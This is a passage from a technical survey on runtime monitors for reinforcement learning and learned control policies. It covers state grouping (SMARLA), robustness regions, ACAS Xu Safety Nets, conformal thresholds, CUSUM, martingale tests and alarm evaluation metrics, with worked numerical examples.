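| 4 | −4 | −6 | (−2, −3) |
| 13 | −3 | −5 | (−1, −2) |

Cells 3 and 13 are in the same group although they are ten metres apart, while cell 4, which is next to cell 3, is in a different group. Grouping by chosen action would put all three together, since the robot goes left in each.

The 18 cells between the chargers form nine groups with d = 1, seven with d = 2, four with d = 4 and one with d = 10. Exact action values always separate states with different best actions, apart from ties, but rounded values may not. With d = 4, for example, cells 1 and 9 fall in the same group even though the robot goes left in one and right in the other.

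If the reference data cover only cells 1 to 9 and someone puts the robot down in cell 13, a monitor that uses these groups raises no alarm. This does no harm if the second half of the corridor is a true copy of the first. But a real monitor has only the network's estimates of Q*, which may be wrong. If the floor in the second half is wet and the network has not learned to account for that, it still gives cell 13 the values of a dry cell, and the monitor misses the difference.

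### SMARLA: from visited groups to a predicted violation

Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues (2023), in *SMARLA*, built a monitor for reinforcement learning policies on these groups. It predicts whether the current episode will end in a safety violation, so it addresses failure and not novelty. It works as follows:

1. Run the trained policy from different starting states, and label each episode safe or unsafe.
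2. Round the action values at every step to find the state's group, and list all the groups that occur.
3. Turn each episode into a record with a 1 for every group it visited and a 0 for every other group on the list.
4. Train a random forest on the labelled records. A random forest consists of many decision trees, each grown from a random sample of the data, and it averages their predictions.
5. In operation, update the record at every step and let the forest estimate the probability of a violation.

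An episode that has visited the first and third of four listed groups has the record 1010. The record omits the order and length of the visits.

The forest's estimate comes with an interval, mean ± 1.96 σ/√m, where σ is the standard deviation of its m trees' predictions. In the main tests, SMARLA raised an alarm when the upper end of this interval reached 50 per cent.

Zolfagharian and colleagues tested SMARLA on 1,000 new episodes of each of three simulated tasks. They counted a violation when the cart in Cartpole moved too far from the centre of its track, the car in Mountain Car crossed the left edge, or a car on a three-lane highway hit another vehicle.

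| | Cartpole | Mountain Car | Highway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training episodes (unsafe ones) | 2,200 (215) | 2,200 (279) | 4,000 (222) |
| Width d | 0.11 | 5 | 0.2 |
| Different states in the data | 424,962 | 247,035 | 115,730 |
| Groups | 1,659 | 13,171 | 136 |
| Violations predicted | 99 of 99 | 132 of 132 | 40 of 59 |
| Safe episodes with a false alarm | 11 of 901 | 2 of 868 | 46 of 941 |
| Average step of the alarm | 41 | 21 | 4 |
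| Average steps left before the violation | 104 | 74 | 3 |

On the first two tasks, the monitor predicted every violation, usually with most of the episode left to run. It raised false alarms in at most about 1 per cent of safe episodes.

The highway results are much weaker. SMARLA missed almost a third of the collisions, and fewer than half of its alarms (40 of 86) were correct. Zolfagharian and colleagues report precision and recall above 96 per cent for this task, but these figures look better because they weight each class by its size. A monitor that never raised an alarm would have classified 94 per cent of these episodes correctly. Their macro F1-score, which gives safe and unsafe episodes equal weight, levelled off at about 85 per cent.

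Replacing the ones and zeros with visit counts raised that score to about 92 per cent by step 20, but also increased the number of safe episodes with a false alarm from 46 to 67. Most of the benefit came late, when on average 30 per cent of the episode remained.

Waiting until the lower end of the interval passed 50 per cent removed all 11 false alarms in Cartpole and delayed the average alarm from step 41 to step 57. However, the interval only describes disagreement among the trees, and it shrinks as more trees are added. With a mean of 45 per cent and a standard deviation of 40 points, the upper end is about 53 per cent for 100 trees, which raises an alarm. For 1,000 trees it is 47 per cent, which does not, although the evidence about the episode is the same.

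Accuracy fell when d was too large, because few groups remained, and when d was very small, because the forest had too many groups to learn from.

For Mountain Car, accuracy stayed high for widths up to 1,000, which is odd given the range of possible returns. Each step carries a penalty of 1, an episode lasts at most 200 steps, and crossing the left edge carries a penalty of 200, so every true action value lies between about −400 and 0. With d = 1,000, all states should fall in one group, and the forest would have no way to tell them apart. The network's estimates must therefore have been outside the range of possible returns. SMARLA can still use such estimates, because it needs only patterns that recur before violations. But the groups then reflect this network's errors as well as the task, so retraining the policy would make the old list of groups useless.

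None of the test episodes involved a distribution shift, but a few steps fell in groups missing from the list. Zolfagharian and colleagues write that the system can stop when this happens, which is the cautious choice, or the monitor can ignore the unknown group and continue with the known ones. They ignored the unknown groups because there were few of them and the forest could still classify the episodes correctly.

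That reasoning fails under a large shift. If every state of an episode fell in an unknown group, the record would remain all zeros and the forest's estimate would stay at its starting value, however long the episode lasted. A builder who wants to detect novelty should therefore keep the unknown groups as a signal separate from the forest's estimate. The episode-by-episode count used for grid cells can estimate how often this signal would cause false alarms.

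SMARLA needs no access to the network's weights or training data, and each prediction takes a few milliseconds. However, it only works with policies that choose from a fixed list of actions and compute a value for each. It also needs recorded violations, which a good policy rarely produces.

### Robustness regions

Grouping states by action or value ignores where they lie in the state space. *STACHE* (Elashkin and Grumberg, 2025) keeps some of this information by requiring the states in a region to be connected. It proposes these regions for explaining a policy's individual decisions and does not use them as a monitor.

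Each state is a list of variables. The distance between two states is the sum of the differences in their numerical variables, plus 1 for each categorical variable, such as colour, that differs. States at distance 1 are neighbours. The robustness region of a state s₀ contains every state that can be reached from s₀ through a chain of neighbours in which the policy always chooses the same action.

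To find the region, the algorithm starts at s₀ and checks which action the policy takes in each neighbouring state. It keeps the states where the action is the same as at s₀, continues from those, and stops wherever the action differs. Among the states where it stops, the ones closest to s₀ show the smallest change that would alter the decision.

In the corridor, the robot goes left in cells 1 to 4 and right in cells 6 to 9. If it also goes right in cell 5, where both directions are equally good, the first half has two robustness regions and the second half has two more. Cells 3 and 13 now lie in different regions, so a monitor whose reference data covered only the first half could detect that the robot had moved to the second half.

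Elashkin and Grumberg tested the method on Taxi, a simulated task in which a taxi on a small grid collects a passenger and drives to a destination. For a fully trained policy, the region around one pickup state contained three states that differed only in the destination, because moving the taxi or the passenger changed the action. The region around another state, in which the taxi drove south to reach its passenger, contained 125 states. Halfway through training, the policy took a wrong turn in that second state, and the region around it contained no other states.

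An alarm that fires whenever the policy leaves a robustness region would be useless for detecting novelty. The region includes every connected state with the same action, so a step to a neighbouring state outside it always means a new action. For example, a taxi that drives south and then picks up its passenger leaves the southbound region on arrival, even on an ordinary trip. The alarm would only show that the policy had changed its action, which is already visible from the action itself.

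A jump to a distant region is more suspicious, especially if the action stays the same, as when the robot goes from cell 3 to cell 13. The evidence of a fault here is the size of the jump, which a monitor can measure from two consecutive states without computing any regions.

Staying inside a robustness region does not show that a state is familiar, either, because the region's boundary marks where the policy's decision changes, which need not be where the reference data ends. Elashkin and Grumberg build the regions from hypothetical variations of a state, and note that the policy may be unable to reach some of them. A fault could put the taxi in one of the 125 southbound states that it never visits in normal operation, and the taxi would still drive south.

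The regions could still serve as the cells of a monitor that counts visits. An alarm in a region would then mean that no reference episode had entered that connected patch of states. The cells would vary greatly in size, and a single visit to any of the 125 southbound states would mark them all as familiar.

Region size might also help in judging how much an unfamiliar input matters. In a simple navigation task, Elashkin and Grumberg found a state whose region contained only two states, so almost any small change in position or direction would have changed the action. A sensor error there would affect behaviour more than one in the middle of a large region. But a small region can also reflect a precise decision rather than a fragile one. The pickup region, for example, was small because a pickup is only right when the taxi and the passenger are in the same place.

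### Safety Nets

Aircraft collision avoidance is unusual because a reference decision exists for every state on a grid. ACAS Xu, a system for unmanned aircraft, looks up its advice in tables that its designers computed in advance from a Markov decision process. The tables need gigabytes of memory, but current aircraft computers have a few hundred megabytes. Neural networks that imitate the tables are far smaller, but they make mistakes. These networks are policies in the sense used here, but they are not products of reinforcement learning because they learn by copying the tables' action values, not by trial and error.

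The networks' mistakes are most common in states where the lookup table advises a turn, which is also where they do the most damage. Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026), in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, compared five widely used networks with the tables. The networks agreed with the table in 92 to 99 per cent of states where it advises that no manoeuvre is necessary, but in only 57 to 70 per cent of states where it advises a turn.

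A Safety Net corrects such mistakes by keeping the part of the table that the network gets wrong. Damour, De Grancey and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, introduced this combination. Their method has four steps:

1. Cut the input space into boxes along the values at which the table has entries.
2. For each box, use a verifier to work out which advice the network could give anywhere inside, and compare it with the table's advice.
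3. Store the table entries for every box where the verifier cannot confirm that the two agree.
4. In flight, check first whether the current state lies in a stored box. If it does, use the table's advice, and otherwise use the network's.

The verifier first runs a fast approximate calculation, then applies slower solvers to the boxes that are still undecided. If a box remains unresolved, its entries go into the net even though the network may be correct for that box. This takes up memory but cannot cause a wrong answer. The 2021 work covered 304,000 boxes, with the speeds of both aircraft and the time to closest approach fixed.

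Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, replaced the verifier with an exhaustive check. They ran the networks on every grid point and stored each point where the answer was wrong. They tested this on HCAS and VCAS, simplified open-source versions of the horizontal and vertical systems.

| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
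| Points where the network is right, on average | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Memory for the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Memory for the stored points | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Average time per decision (processor only) | 20 µs | 46 µs |

Both combinations would fit on current aircraft computers and are much faster than necessary for a system that updates its advice once a second. In VCAS, the 2 per cent of points that the networks get wrong take up over 99 per cent of the memory. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a more compact file format would shrink the VCAS total from about 223 to 20 MiB. The full ACAS X systems have many more states, so their Safety Nets would be considerably larger.

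At grid points, the combined system always gives the table's advice, and a worse network only means storing more points. Between grid points, the guarantee is weaker than in the 2021 version, because the 2026 system rounds each live state to the nearest grid point, while the 2021 version's boxes cover all the space inside them. Far from the aircraft, VCAS has grid points for relative altitude only every 1,000 feet, so the system treats an intruder 5,400 feet above as if it were 5,000 feet above.

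A Safety Net that agrees with the table would also reproduce any errors in it. Boniol and colleagues tested ten properties that earlier researchers had specified as requirements for the networks, such as what advice to give when an intruder is in a certain position. Four of the ten failed on at least one of the five tables.

Boniol and colleagues do not use networks. They store the exact set of states that receives each piece of advice in a binary decision diagram, the kind of graph that Cheng and colleagues used for activation patterns. This groups the states in each table, about 90 million of them, by chosen action without error. It reduces each table from 944 MB to between 1.8 and 2.8 MB, because neighbouring states usually receive the same advice. However, the diagrams leave out the costs of the other actions, which ACAS Xu needs when several intruders are nearby.

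### Known bad regions and unknown regions

A Safety Net switches to the table in regions where its builders know the network fails. These regions often differ from the ones where a novelty monitor raises an alarm, which its builders know nothing about. Boniol and colleagues attribute the networks' errors to the narrow, complicated boundaries between different pieces of advice. These boundaries can run through the middle of the normal operating range, where reference data may be plentiful, so a novelty monitor could fail to raise an alarm there when the network gives the wrong advice.

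A Safety Net has the opposite weakness. The VCAS grid covers vertical speeds up to 100 feet per second, but the standard for the full system allows about 167. If the software rounded an intruder's speed of 150 to the nearest grid value, as it does for states between grid points, it would return the table's advice for 100 without any warning. HCAS assumes both aircraft fly at 200 feet per second and does not take speed as an input, so no speed could trigger its net.

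When a state is on no list, a Safety Net treats the network as correct, while a novelty monitor raises an alarm. This is justified for a Safety Net because its builders checked every grid point and listed every one the network gets wrong. SMARLA does the same for unknown groups, but without that check.

An unnecessary handover to the table does not make a Safety Net less accurate, because the table's output is correct by definition. Its builders can therefore store every box they are unsure about. A novelty monitor has no known correct output to use instead, and each false alarm may stop the system or call in a person.

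A combined monitor would let the policy act in regions that its builders had checked, switch to a backup in regions where they knew it failed, and raise an alarm everywhere else. For VCAS, a range check on the inputs would supply the missing alarm. Most reinforcement learning policies have no table to check against, since a builder with a complete table would have little reason to train a policy except to save memory. Simulated failures can reveal some bad regions, as they do for SMARLA. But a region without recorded failures may be one that the policy seldom visited during testing, so the builder would need to require a minimum number of visits before counting a region as checked.

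## From region signals to an alarm

A monitor with a false alarm rate of 1 per cent per step raises ten false alarms, on average, in 1,000 steps without shift. If the steps are independent, only about one 1,000-step episode in 23,000 has no false alarms. Dependence between steps leaves the average at ten but bunches the alarms together. If they always come five at a time, an episode has two bunches on average, and about 14 per cent of episodes have no false alarms.

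An operator who wants false alarms in at most 1 per cent of 1,000-step episodes could lower the false-alarm rate to 1 in 100,000 per step. This works however the steps depend on one another, because the chance of at least one false alarm in an episode is at most the sum of the chances at each step. But such a monitor reacts only to extreme inputs, and the builder needs several hundred thousand reference steps to estimate a rate that low. Combining evidence from many steps is usually better.

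### Thresholds from held-out data

The simplest way to set a threshold is to compute the monitor's score on shift-free data and take a high quantile, such as the 99th percentile. The score can be a distance or the visit count of a cell. For visit counts, the threshold is a low quantile instead, because low counts signal shift. As with visit counts for tree leaves, these data must be separate from the data used to build the regions.

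Conformal calibration adjusts the quantile so that the false alarm rate holds for a finite sample. With n held-out scores and a target rate α, the threshold is the k-th smallest score, where

k = ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉

and the brackets mean rounding up. If the new score and the held-out scores are exchangeable, the new score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places when all of them are sorted. With 999 held-out scores and α = 1 per cent, k is 990. The new score exceeds the threshold only if it takes one of the top ten places out of 1,000, which has a probability of 1 per cent. With fewer than 99 scores, k is larger than n, and no threshold can guarantee 1 per cent without switching the monitor off.

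Data are exchangeable if every ordering is equally probable. The states within one episode are not exchangeable. When a cart moves steadily to the right, for example, each new position is the highest so far. A monitor that compares each position with the earlier ones therefore raises an alarm at every step after the first 99, although nothing has shifted. Calibrating on steps from other episodes avoids this problem, but false alarms still occur in clusters.

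Whole episodes are exchangeable if each starts afresh under the same conditions. The builder can therefore give each reference episode a single score, the highest of its step scores. With 99 reference episodes, the threshold for α = 1 per cent is the highest of the 99 episode scores. The monitor can still raise its alarm mid-episode, as soon as a step's score exceeds the threshold, and it raises a false alarm in 1 per cent of shift-free episodes.

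That 1 per cent is an average over all the sets of 99 episodes the builder might have recorded. For about one set in 20, the true rate is above 3 per cent, and it stays there for as long as the monitor uses that threshold.

### Combining successive steps

A common rule, used by the robot monitor MIND, requires several alarms in a row. If false alarms are independent and occur on 1 per cent of steps, three in a row occur only about once in a million steps. But if each false alarm has an 80 per cent chance of being followed by another, and the overall rate is still 1 per cent, then 1,000 steps contain two runs of false alarms on average. Of these runs, 64 per cent reach three alarms, so the rule raises about 1.3 false alarms per 1,000 steps, more than a thousand times the rate under independence.

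The rule can also miss an intermittent signal. If a shift puts every fifth input in an unfamiliar region, three alarms in a row never occur. The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page published in 1954, handles this case:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + x_t − k)

Here S₀ = 0, and x_t is 1 if the input at step t falls in an unfamiliar region and 0 otherwise. The constant k lies between the normal rate of unfamiliar inputs and the rate under a shift worth detecting. The monitor raises an alarm when S_t reaches a limit h. With k = 0.1, an unfamiliar input adds 0.9 and a familiar one subtracts 0.1, but the sum never falls below zero. Starting from zero, the sum returns to zero nine familiar inputs after a single unfamiliar one. If every fifth input is unfamiliar, the sum is 0.9, 1.4, 1.9 and 2.4 after the first four unfamiliar inputs, so a monitor with h = 2 raises an alarm at the fourth. x_t can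 also be a distance.

Builders usually choose h to give a desired average run length, the average number of steps before a false alarm. Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026) point out in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* that, under this kind of guarantee, a false alarm can still be certain to happen eventually. With an average run length of 10,000 steps, the chance of a false alarm is roughly 10 per cent in the first 1,000 steps and over 99 per cent in the first 50,000.

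The standard calculations for h also assume independent inputs, and smoothing a signal can violate that assumption badly. Saberi Khomami and Vassileva (2026), in *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, monitored the returns of two simulated agents while they were still learning. After each episode, a statistical test at a significance level of 0.02 per cent compared recent returns with earlier ones. That level implies about four false alarms in the 20,000 episodes before the deliberate change. The test raised almost no alarms on the raw returns, but about 300 after each return was averaged with the previous seven. Neighbouring averages are far from independent because they share seven of their eight episodes. Some of the 300 alarms may reflect real changes, since the agents were learning. But on the raw returns, the test missed the deliberate change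 in two runs out of three.

### Betting against "no shift"

Martingale tests limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however long the monitor runs. They treat monitoring as a series of bets. The monitor starts with an imaginary wealth of W₀ = 1 and multiplies it at each step by a factor b_t that depends on what happens:

W_t = W_(t−1) · b_t

The factor must never be negative, and if there is no shift, its expected value given everything observed so far must be at most 1. The wealth is then a supermartingale, or a martingale if the expected value is exactly 1. Wealth is not expected to grow without a shift, so large wealth is evidence of one.

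Suppose an input has a 1 per cent chance of falling in an unfamiliar region, whatever happened before. The monitor could use a factor of 10.9 for an unfamiliar input and 0.9 for a familiar one, because

0.01 × 10.9 + 0.99 × 0.9 = 1

Two unfamiliar inputs in a row bring the wealth from 1 to about 119.

An alarm at a wealth of 100 has at most a 1 per cent chance of ever being false. To see why, choose any number of steps T, and let the monitor stop betting when its wealth reaches 100, or after T steps if it never does. No bet was favourable, so its expected wealth on stopping is at most 1. In the runs with an alarm the final wealth is at least 100, and in the others it is at least 0. Therefore

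1 ≥ E[final wealth] ≥ 100 × P(alarm within T steps)

and the probability of an alarm is at most 1/100. Since this is true for every T, it is also true for a run without end. The general result is Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville published in 1939: the chance that the wealth ever reaches 1/α is at most α. Researchers call such tests anytime-valid because the operator can check them after every step and stop at any time.

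The bound holds only if the wealth starts at 1 and never becomes negative, the monitor fixes each bet before observing the outcome, and each bet is fair given the whole past. Dependence between steps can violate the last condition. If an unfamiliar input has an 80 per cent chance of being followed by another, the expected factor after an unfamiliar input is 0.8 × 10.9 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 8.9, instead of the 1 required for a fair bet, and the bound no longer holds. The 1 per cent also applies to only one series of bets, so a monitor that resets its wealth to 1 at the start of every episode has a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm in each episode.

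### One bet per episode

One way to obtain fair bets is to bet on whole episodes. Luo, Sinha and colleagues (2022), in *Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction*, do this for robots that repeat a task, such as aircraft taxiing along a runway. Each new episode is paired with one held back from the reference data, and a small neural network guesses which of the two is more recent. Without a shift it should be right half the time. A correct guess multiplies the wealth by 1.462 and a wrong one by 0.538, which average 1. After n guesses, S of them correct, the wealth is

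W_n = e^S / ((1 + e)/2)ⁿ

After each guess, the network trains further on its recent examples, including the new episode, so it can learn to recognise a shift it has not seen before. Even if every guess is correct, the wealth takes 13 episodes to reach 100. Luo and colleagues say the method suits gradual changes over many episodes and should not be used to trigger a safety intervention within a single episode.

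The proof shows that each guess, taken alone, has a 50 per cent chance of being correct, but Ville's inequality requires the chance to stay at 50 per cent given all earlier guesses. If the monitor reuses a small set of reference episodes that happen to be unusual, the network could be right more than half the time without any shift. Using each reference episode only once would solve this, but it would limit the number of guesses to the number of reference episodes.

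*Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales* (Hindy, Luo and colleagues, 2024) ran several of these tests side by side to find the cause of a shift as well as detect it. In a flight simulator, a learned network estimated an aircraft's position relative to the runway's centre line from camera images, and a conventional controller steered. This system was not a reinforcement learning policy. One test compared images and another compared position estimates, each with a threshold of 100.

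Over 100 trials, the alarm came after an average of 14.9 samples when noise gradually degraded the camera images and 21.7 when the aircraft moved to a new airport. An older type of martingale test took 38.1 and 62.8 samples. Since the minimum is 13, the network must have guessed almost perfectly for the degraded camera. Neither test raised a false alarm, but this does little to confirm the 1 per cent bound, because a test with a true false-alarm rate of 1 per cent would have a 37 per cent chance of raising none in 100 trials. Two tests, each with a threshold of 100, have a combined bound of 2 per cent.

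Knowing the cause made the repair more effective. The degraded camera raised the mean squared error of the position estimates from 0.17 to 0.885. Replacing the sensor brought it back to 0.175, while retraining the network on all the data reduced it only to 0.549.

The older test, a conformal martingale, ranks each new score among all the earlier ones and bets on the rank. After a shift, the shifted scores join the pool, so later ones look increasingly ordinary. Ranking against a fixed reference set prevents this, but the ranks then depend on each other because they all use the same set. *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026) accounts for this dependence by calculating the exact probabilities of the next rank given the earlier ranks and betting against those probabilities.

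Liu and colleagues build on a different solution, by Shaer and colleagues, which charges a penalty on every bet to allow for errors in the reference set. If p is the share of reference scores at or below the new one, p averages about ½ without a shift. With a simple version of the penalty, a bet gains on average only if the mean of p differs from ½ by more than

ε = √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) )

where n is the number of reference scores and δ is the accepted risk that the reference set is less accurate than this. With δ = 1 per cent, ε is about 0.05 for 1,000 scores and 0.16 for 100. The total risk of ever raising a false alarm is then about 2 per cent, one from the bets and one from the reference set. The method assumes independent scores, so a policy's builder should use one score per episode, and with only 100 reference episodes the monitor will miss moderate shifts.

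Liu and colleagues mainly address late shifts. A monitor that keeps betting while nothing is wrong loses wealth. In the example with factors of 10.9 and 0.9, 100 familiar inputs reduce the wealth to 0.00003, and reaching 100 then takes seven unfamiliar inputs instead of two. Liu and colleagues therefore divide the starting wealth among many bettors, each of which holds its share until its own starting time, so a bettor that starts shortly after a shift still has its full share. If that share is one ten-thousandth, it has to grow a millionfold to reach 100, which takes three times as long as growing a hundredfold.

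They prove that if the chance of ever raising a false alarm is limited, the detection delay must grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the time before the shift. In their tests on artificial data and distorted photographs, their method detected shifts two to five times faster than earlier methods when the shift came after 4,000 to 8,000 ordinary samples.

### Bets within an episode

A monitor that has to react within an episode can bet on single steps if it has a model of what normally happens next. Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models*, use models that give a range for the probability of each next state. In their example, an agent walks along a line of cells. When it tries to move right, the model says that it succeeds with a probability between 0.65 and 0.85 and otherwise slips to the left. A factor of 1.1 for a success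 and 0.4 for a slip is fair, because even the most favourable probability gives

0.85 × 1.1 + 0.15 × 0.4 = 0.995

Suppose wind then raises the chance of success to 0.95. The wealth grows by about 4.5 per cent per attempt and takes roughly 100 attempts to reach 100.

The monitor must also record the direction of each move. The wind lowers the chance of a successful move to the left to 0.55, but if the agent tries both directions equally often, 75 per cent of its moves succeed, as they did without wind. A monitor that counted successes without recording direction would therefore miss the change. A monitor that tested every cell separately would need many visits to each, so Kurečka and colleagues combine evidence from transitions that are similar in features that the designer chooses.

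The cells of a partition could be the states of such a model, with ranges estimated from reference data. The test allows dependent steps, but the true probability must lie within the range after every possible history, which is hard to ensure with large cells. For example, a cart that has just entered a cell from the left is less likely to leave it on the right at the next step than one that has almost crossed it, but a model that records only the cell has the same ranges for both.

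### Stopping a robot at the alarm

Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, monitor a safety function instead of a model. A barrier certificate is a function B that is never negative, is at least 1 in every unsafe state, and does not increase on average from one step to the next. By Ville's inequality, a run that starts where B = 0.05 has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever becoming unsafe. But when a neural network learns B from data, B may increase on average, and a change in the environment can invalidate a correct certificate.

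The monitor tests that condition with the factor

b = 1 + λ (B_new − B_old)

If B rises from 0.2 to 0.25 and λ = 3, the wealth grows by 15 per cent. The monitor sets λ before each step, higher if B has been rising and zero if it has been falling. It keeps λ at or below 1/B_old so the factor cannot become negative. As long as the certificate is valid, the bet is fair given the whole past, even though successive states depend on each other. A region-based monitor can use this kind of test only if its builder knows how its score should change on average.

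Cao and colleagues tested the monitor on π0.5, the imitation-trained robot model that MIND also monitored. In simulation, the robot performed three tasks under six faults, such as rotated movement commands or a constant push on the hand. A run counted as unsafe if the robot left a box-shaped workspace. The robot did so in 83 of 180 faulty runs without intervention, and in 19 when the alarm locked the arm.

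This result was obtained with a wealth limit that was low at the start of the run, which weakens the false alarm guarantee. The table compares this limit with two others. The counts were calculated from the percentages that Cao and colleagues report.

| Wealth limit during the run | Bound on false alarms per run | Faulty runs with an alarm | Unsafe runs despite the stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises from 3.7 to 10 | 27% | 137 | 19 |
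| Constant at 10 | 10% | 131 | 40 |
| Falls from 546 to 10 | 10% | 63 | 65 |

With the constant limit, which has the standard guarantee, stopping at the alarm roughly halved the number of unsafe runs. The low early limit prevented another 21 unsafe runs, mostly by raising the alarm sooner. None of the three limits caused a false alarm in 30 runs without a fault. In the fastest failures, the arm left the workspace within 35 to 39 steps, before the monitor had enough evidence to raise an alarm.

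The alarm shows that the certificate is probably no longer valid, which does not always mean danger. A weak push of 10 newtons never drove the arm out of the workspace, but it set off alarms in 15 of 30 runs, and the number of completed tasks fell from 12 to 10. The monitor also read 134 exact quantities from the simulator, including object positions, which a real robot would have to estimate.

A second experiment used a simulated oscillator controlled by a neural network, whose certificate was wrong from the start. Stopping each run at the alarm reduced the share of unsafe runs from 42.9 to 22.7 per cent. In another simulated system, 47 per cent of runs triggered an alarm, although none became unsafe.

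### Shifts within familiar regions

A policy can stay in familiar regions and still show a shift by visiting them at unusual rates. Suppose the reference data fall into four regions with shares 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the deployed policy runs for 100 steps.

| Region | Reference share | Expected steps | Observed steps | (Observed − expected)² / expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 40 | 20 | 10 |
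| B | 0.3 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| C | 0.2 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| D | 0.1 | 10 | 30 | 40 |

No input is novel, so a monitor that checks only for unfamiliar regions raises no alarm. The chi-squared statistic, which is the sum of the last column, is 50. With four regions, independent steps and no shift, it would exceed 7.81 only 5 per cent of the time, so a value of 50 looks like overwhelming evidence of a shift.

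But the steps of a policy are not independent. If the policy stays in each region it chooses for exactly five steps, the 100 steps contain only 20 independent choices. The counts become 4, 6, 4 and 6, the expected counts become 8, 6, 4 and 2, and the statistic falls to 10. This is still above the limit, but the approximation behind the limit is poor when an expected count is as low as 2.

Stays of varying length reduce the evidence further. Suppose that at each step the policy remains in its region with a probability of 0.8 and otherwise picks a region at random according to the reference shares. It again makes a choice every five steps on average, but a few long stays can now dominate the counts. The correlation between two steps that are j steps apart is 0.8ʲ, which inflates the statistic by a factor of

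1 + 2(0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + …) = (1 + 0.8)/(1 − 0.8) = 9

The corrected statistic is 50/9, or about 5.6. This is below the limit, so the evidence does not justify an alarm, although it appeared overwhelming. If the same proportions continued for another 100 steps, the corrected statistic would be about 11, and the monitor would raise an alarm.

The calculation also treats the reference shares as exact. If they came from only 100 independent steps, comparing the two sets of counts would give a statistic of 16.7 instead of 50, even before any correction for dependence. For regions with no visits in the reference data, the formula would divide by an expected count of zero. The builder can avoid this by merging those regions into one and using the Good–Turing estimate, calculated by episode, as its share.

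### Resampling whole episodes

In a real policy, the correlations differ between regions and change during the episode, so no single factor corrects for them. Greenberg and Mannor (2020), in *Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, measured the rewards of a trained policy for HalfCheetah, the simulated running robot. The correlations lasted for hundreds of steps and depended on the stage of the episode. To control false alarms without modelling all this, they resample whole episodes. They developed the method for detecting a fall in a policy's rewards, but it works for any signal recorded in episodes, including region counts:

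1. Record many episodes of the frozen policy without shift.
2. Draw episodes from this record at random, with repetition, and join them into a sequence as long as the period the guarantee should cover, preceded by enough extra episodes to fill the test's first window.
3. Run the complete monitoring procedure on the sequence, with every test it would perform in operation, and keep the most extreme result.
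4. Repeat this many times, and set the alarm limit so that 5 per cent of the sequences exceed it.

Each drawn episode keeps its steps in their original order, so the simulated sequences contain the same correlations as real runs. The limit also accounts for repeated testing. For HalfCheetah, Greenberg and Mannor tested 40 times per episode for 50 episodes, each time using both the last 5 and the last 50 episodes, for a total of 4,000 tests per statistic. Dividing 5 per cent equally among them would allow each only 0.00125 per cent, far stricter than necessary because neighbouring tests use almost the same data.

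In HalfCheetah and two other simulated control tasks, the measured false alarm rates were close to the intended 5 per cent per 30 or 50 episodes. Each measurement came from 100 runs, so it could easily be off by 2 percentage points. Finding the limits took about 30 minutes on one processor for each task and statistic, and the builder has to do it only once, before deployment.

A test can have the correct false alarm rate and still miss real changes. In Pendulum, a test of the average reward failed to detect a decline even when the control cost tripled. The variance of the rewards differed between steps by up to five orders of magnitude, so noise from a few steps hid the change. Greenberg and Mannor's own tests, which give noisy steps less weight, detected every increase in control cost, usually within a few episodes. Region counts could have a similar problem if those for a few regions vary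 greatly between ordinary episodes.

The same procedure can set the limit for almost any rule. For a cumulative sum, the builder records the highest value of S_t in each simulated sequence and uses the 95th percentile of these values as h. For visit frequencies, the builder does the same with the highest chi-squared statistic in each sequence and needs no correction factor.

In a summary of the work, Greenberg names its two main assumptions: the episodes are independent and identically distributed, and the reference episodes are valid. The false-alarm guarantee also covers a fixed period, unlike a martingale test's, so a monitor with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm in 50 episodes has about a 64 per cent chance of at least one false alarm in 1,000 episodes.

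Simulating longer sequences helps only if the record contains enough variety. Suppose a harmless event occurs on average once in 2,000 episodes. There is a 78 per cent chance that a record of 500 episodes doesn't contain it, and then no sequence simulated from that record will contain it either. But there is a 39 per cent chance that it occurs at least once in 1,000 deployed episodes, where it could set off an alarm.

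## How alarm reliability is measured

A builder can set an alarm limit from shift-free episodes alone. Measuring how many shifts the monitor catches requires test episodes with a deliberate shift, and someone has to decide which steps in those episodes should raise an alarm.

### Five measures and what they hide

The detection rate, also known as recall or the true positive rate, is the share of shifted steps at which the monitor raises an alarm. A monitor that raises an alarm at every step has a detection rate of 100 per cent, so the figure means little without the false alarm rate. A low false alarm rate also means little without the detection rate. For example, *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) presents a monitor with a guaranteed limit on alarms in successful runs, but the guarantee does not cover how many failures the monitor catches.

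Both rates depend on whether the tester counts steps or whole runs. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026), for example, counts false alarms per run.

Precision is the share of alarms that are correct. It depends on how often shifts occur, so it can be high in a laboratory test and very low in operation.

The AUROC is the probability that a random shifted step scores higher than a random ordinary one, and it needs no alarm threshold. To measure the false positive rate at 95 per cent detection, the tester picks the threshold that catches 95 per cent of the shifted steps and reports the share of ordinary steps that also exceed it.

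Two hypothetical monitors show what these figures leave out. Monitor A scores 90 per cent of shifted steps above every ordinary step, and the other 10 per cent below every ordinary step. Monitor B scores 10 per cent of ordinary steps above every shifted step, and the other 90 per cent below every shifted step.

| | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| False positive rate at 95% detection | 100% | 10% |
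| Detection rate without any false alarms | 90% | 0% |

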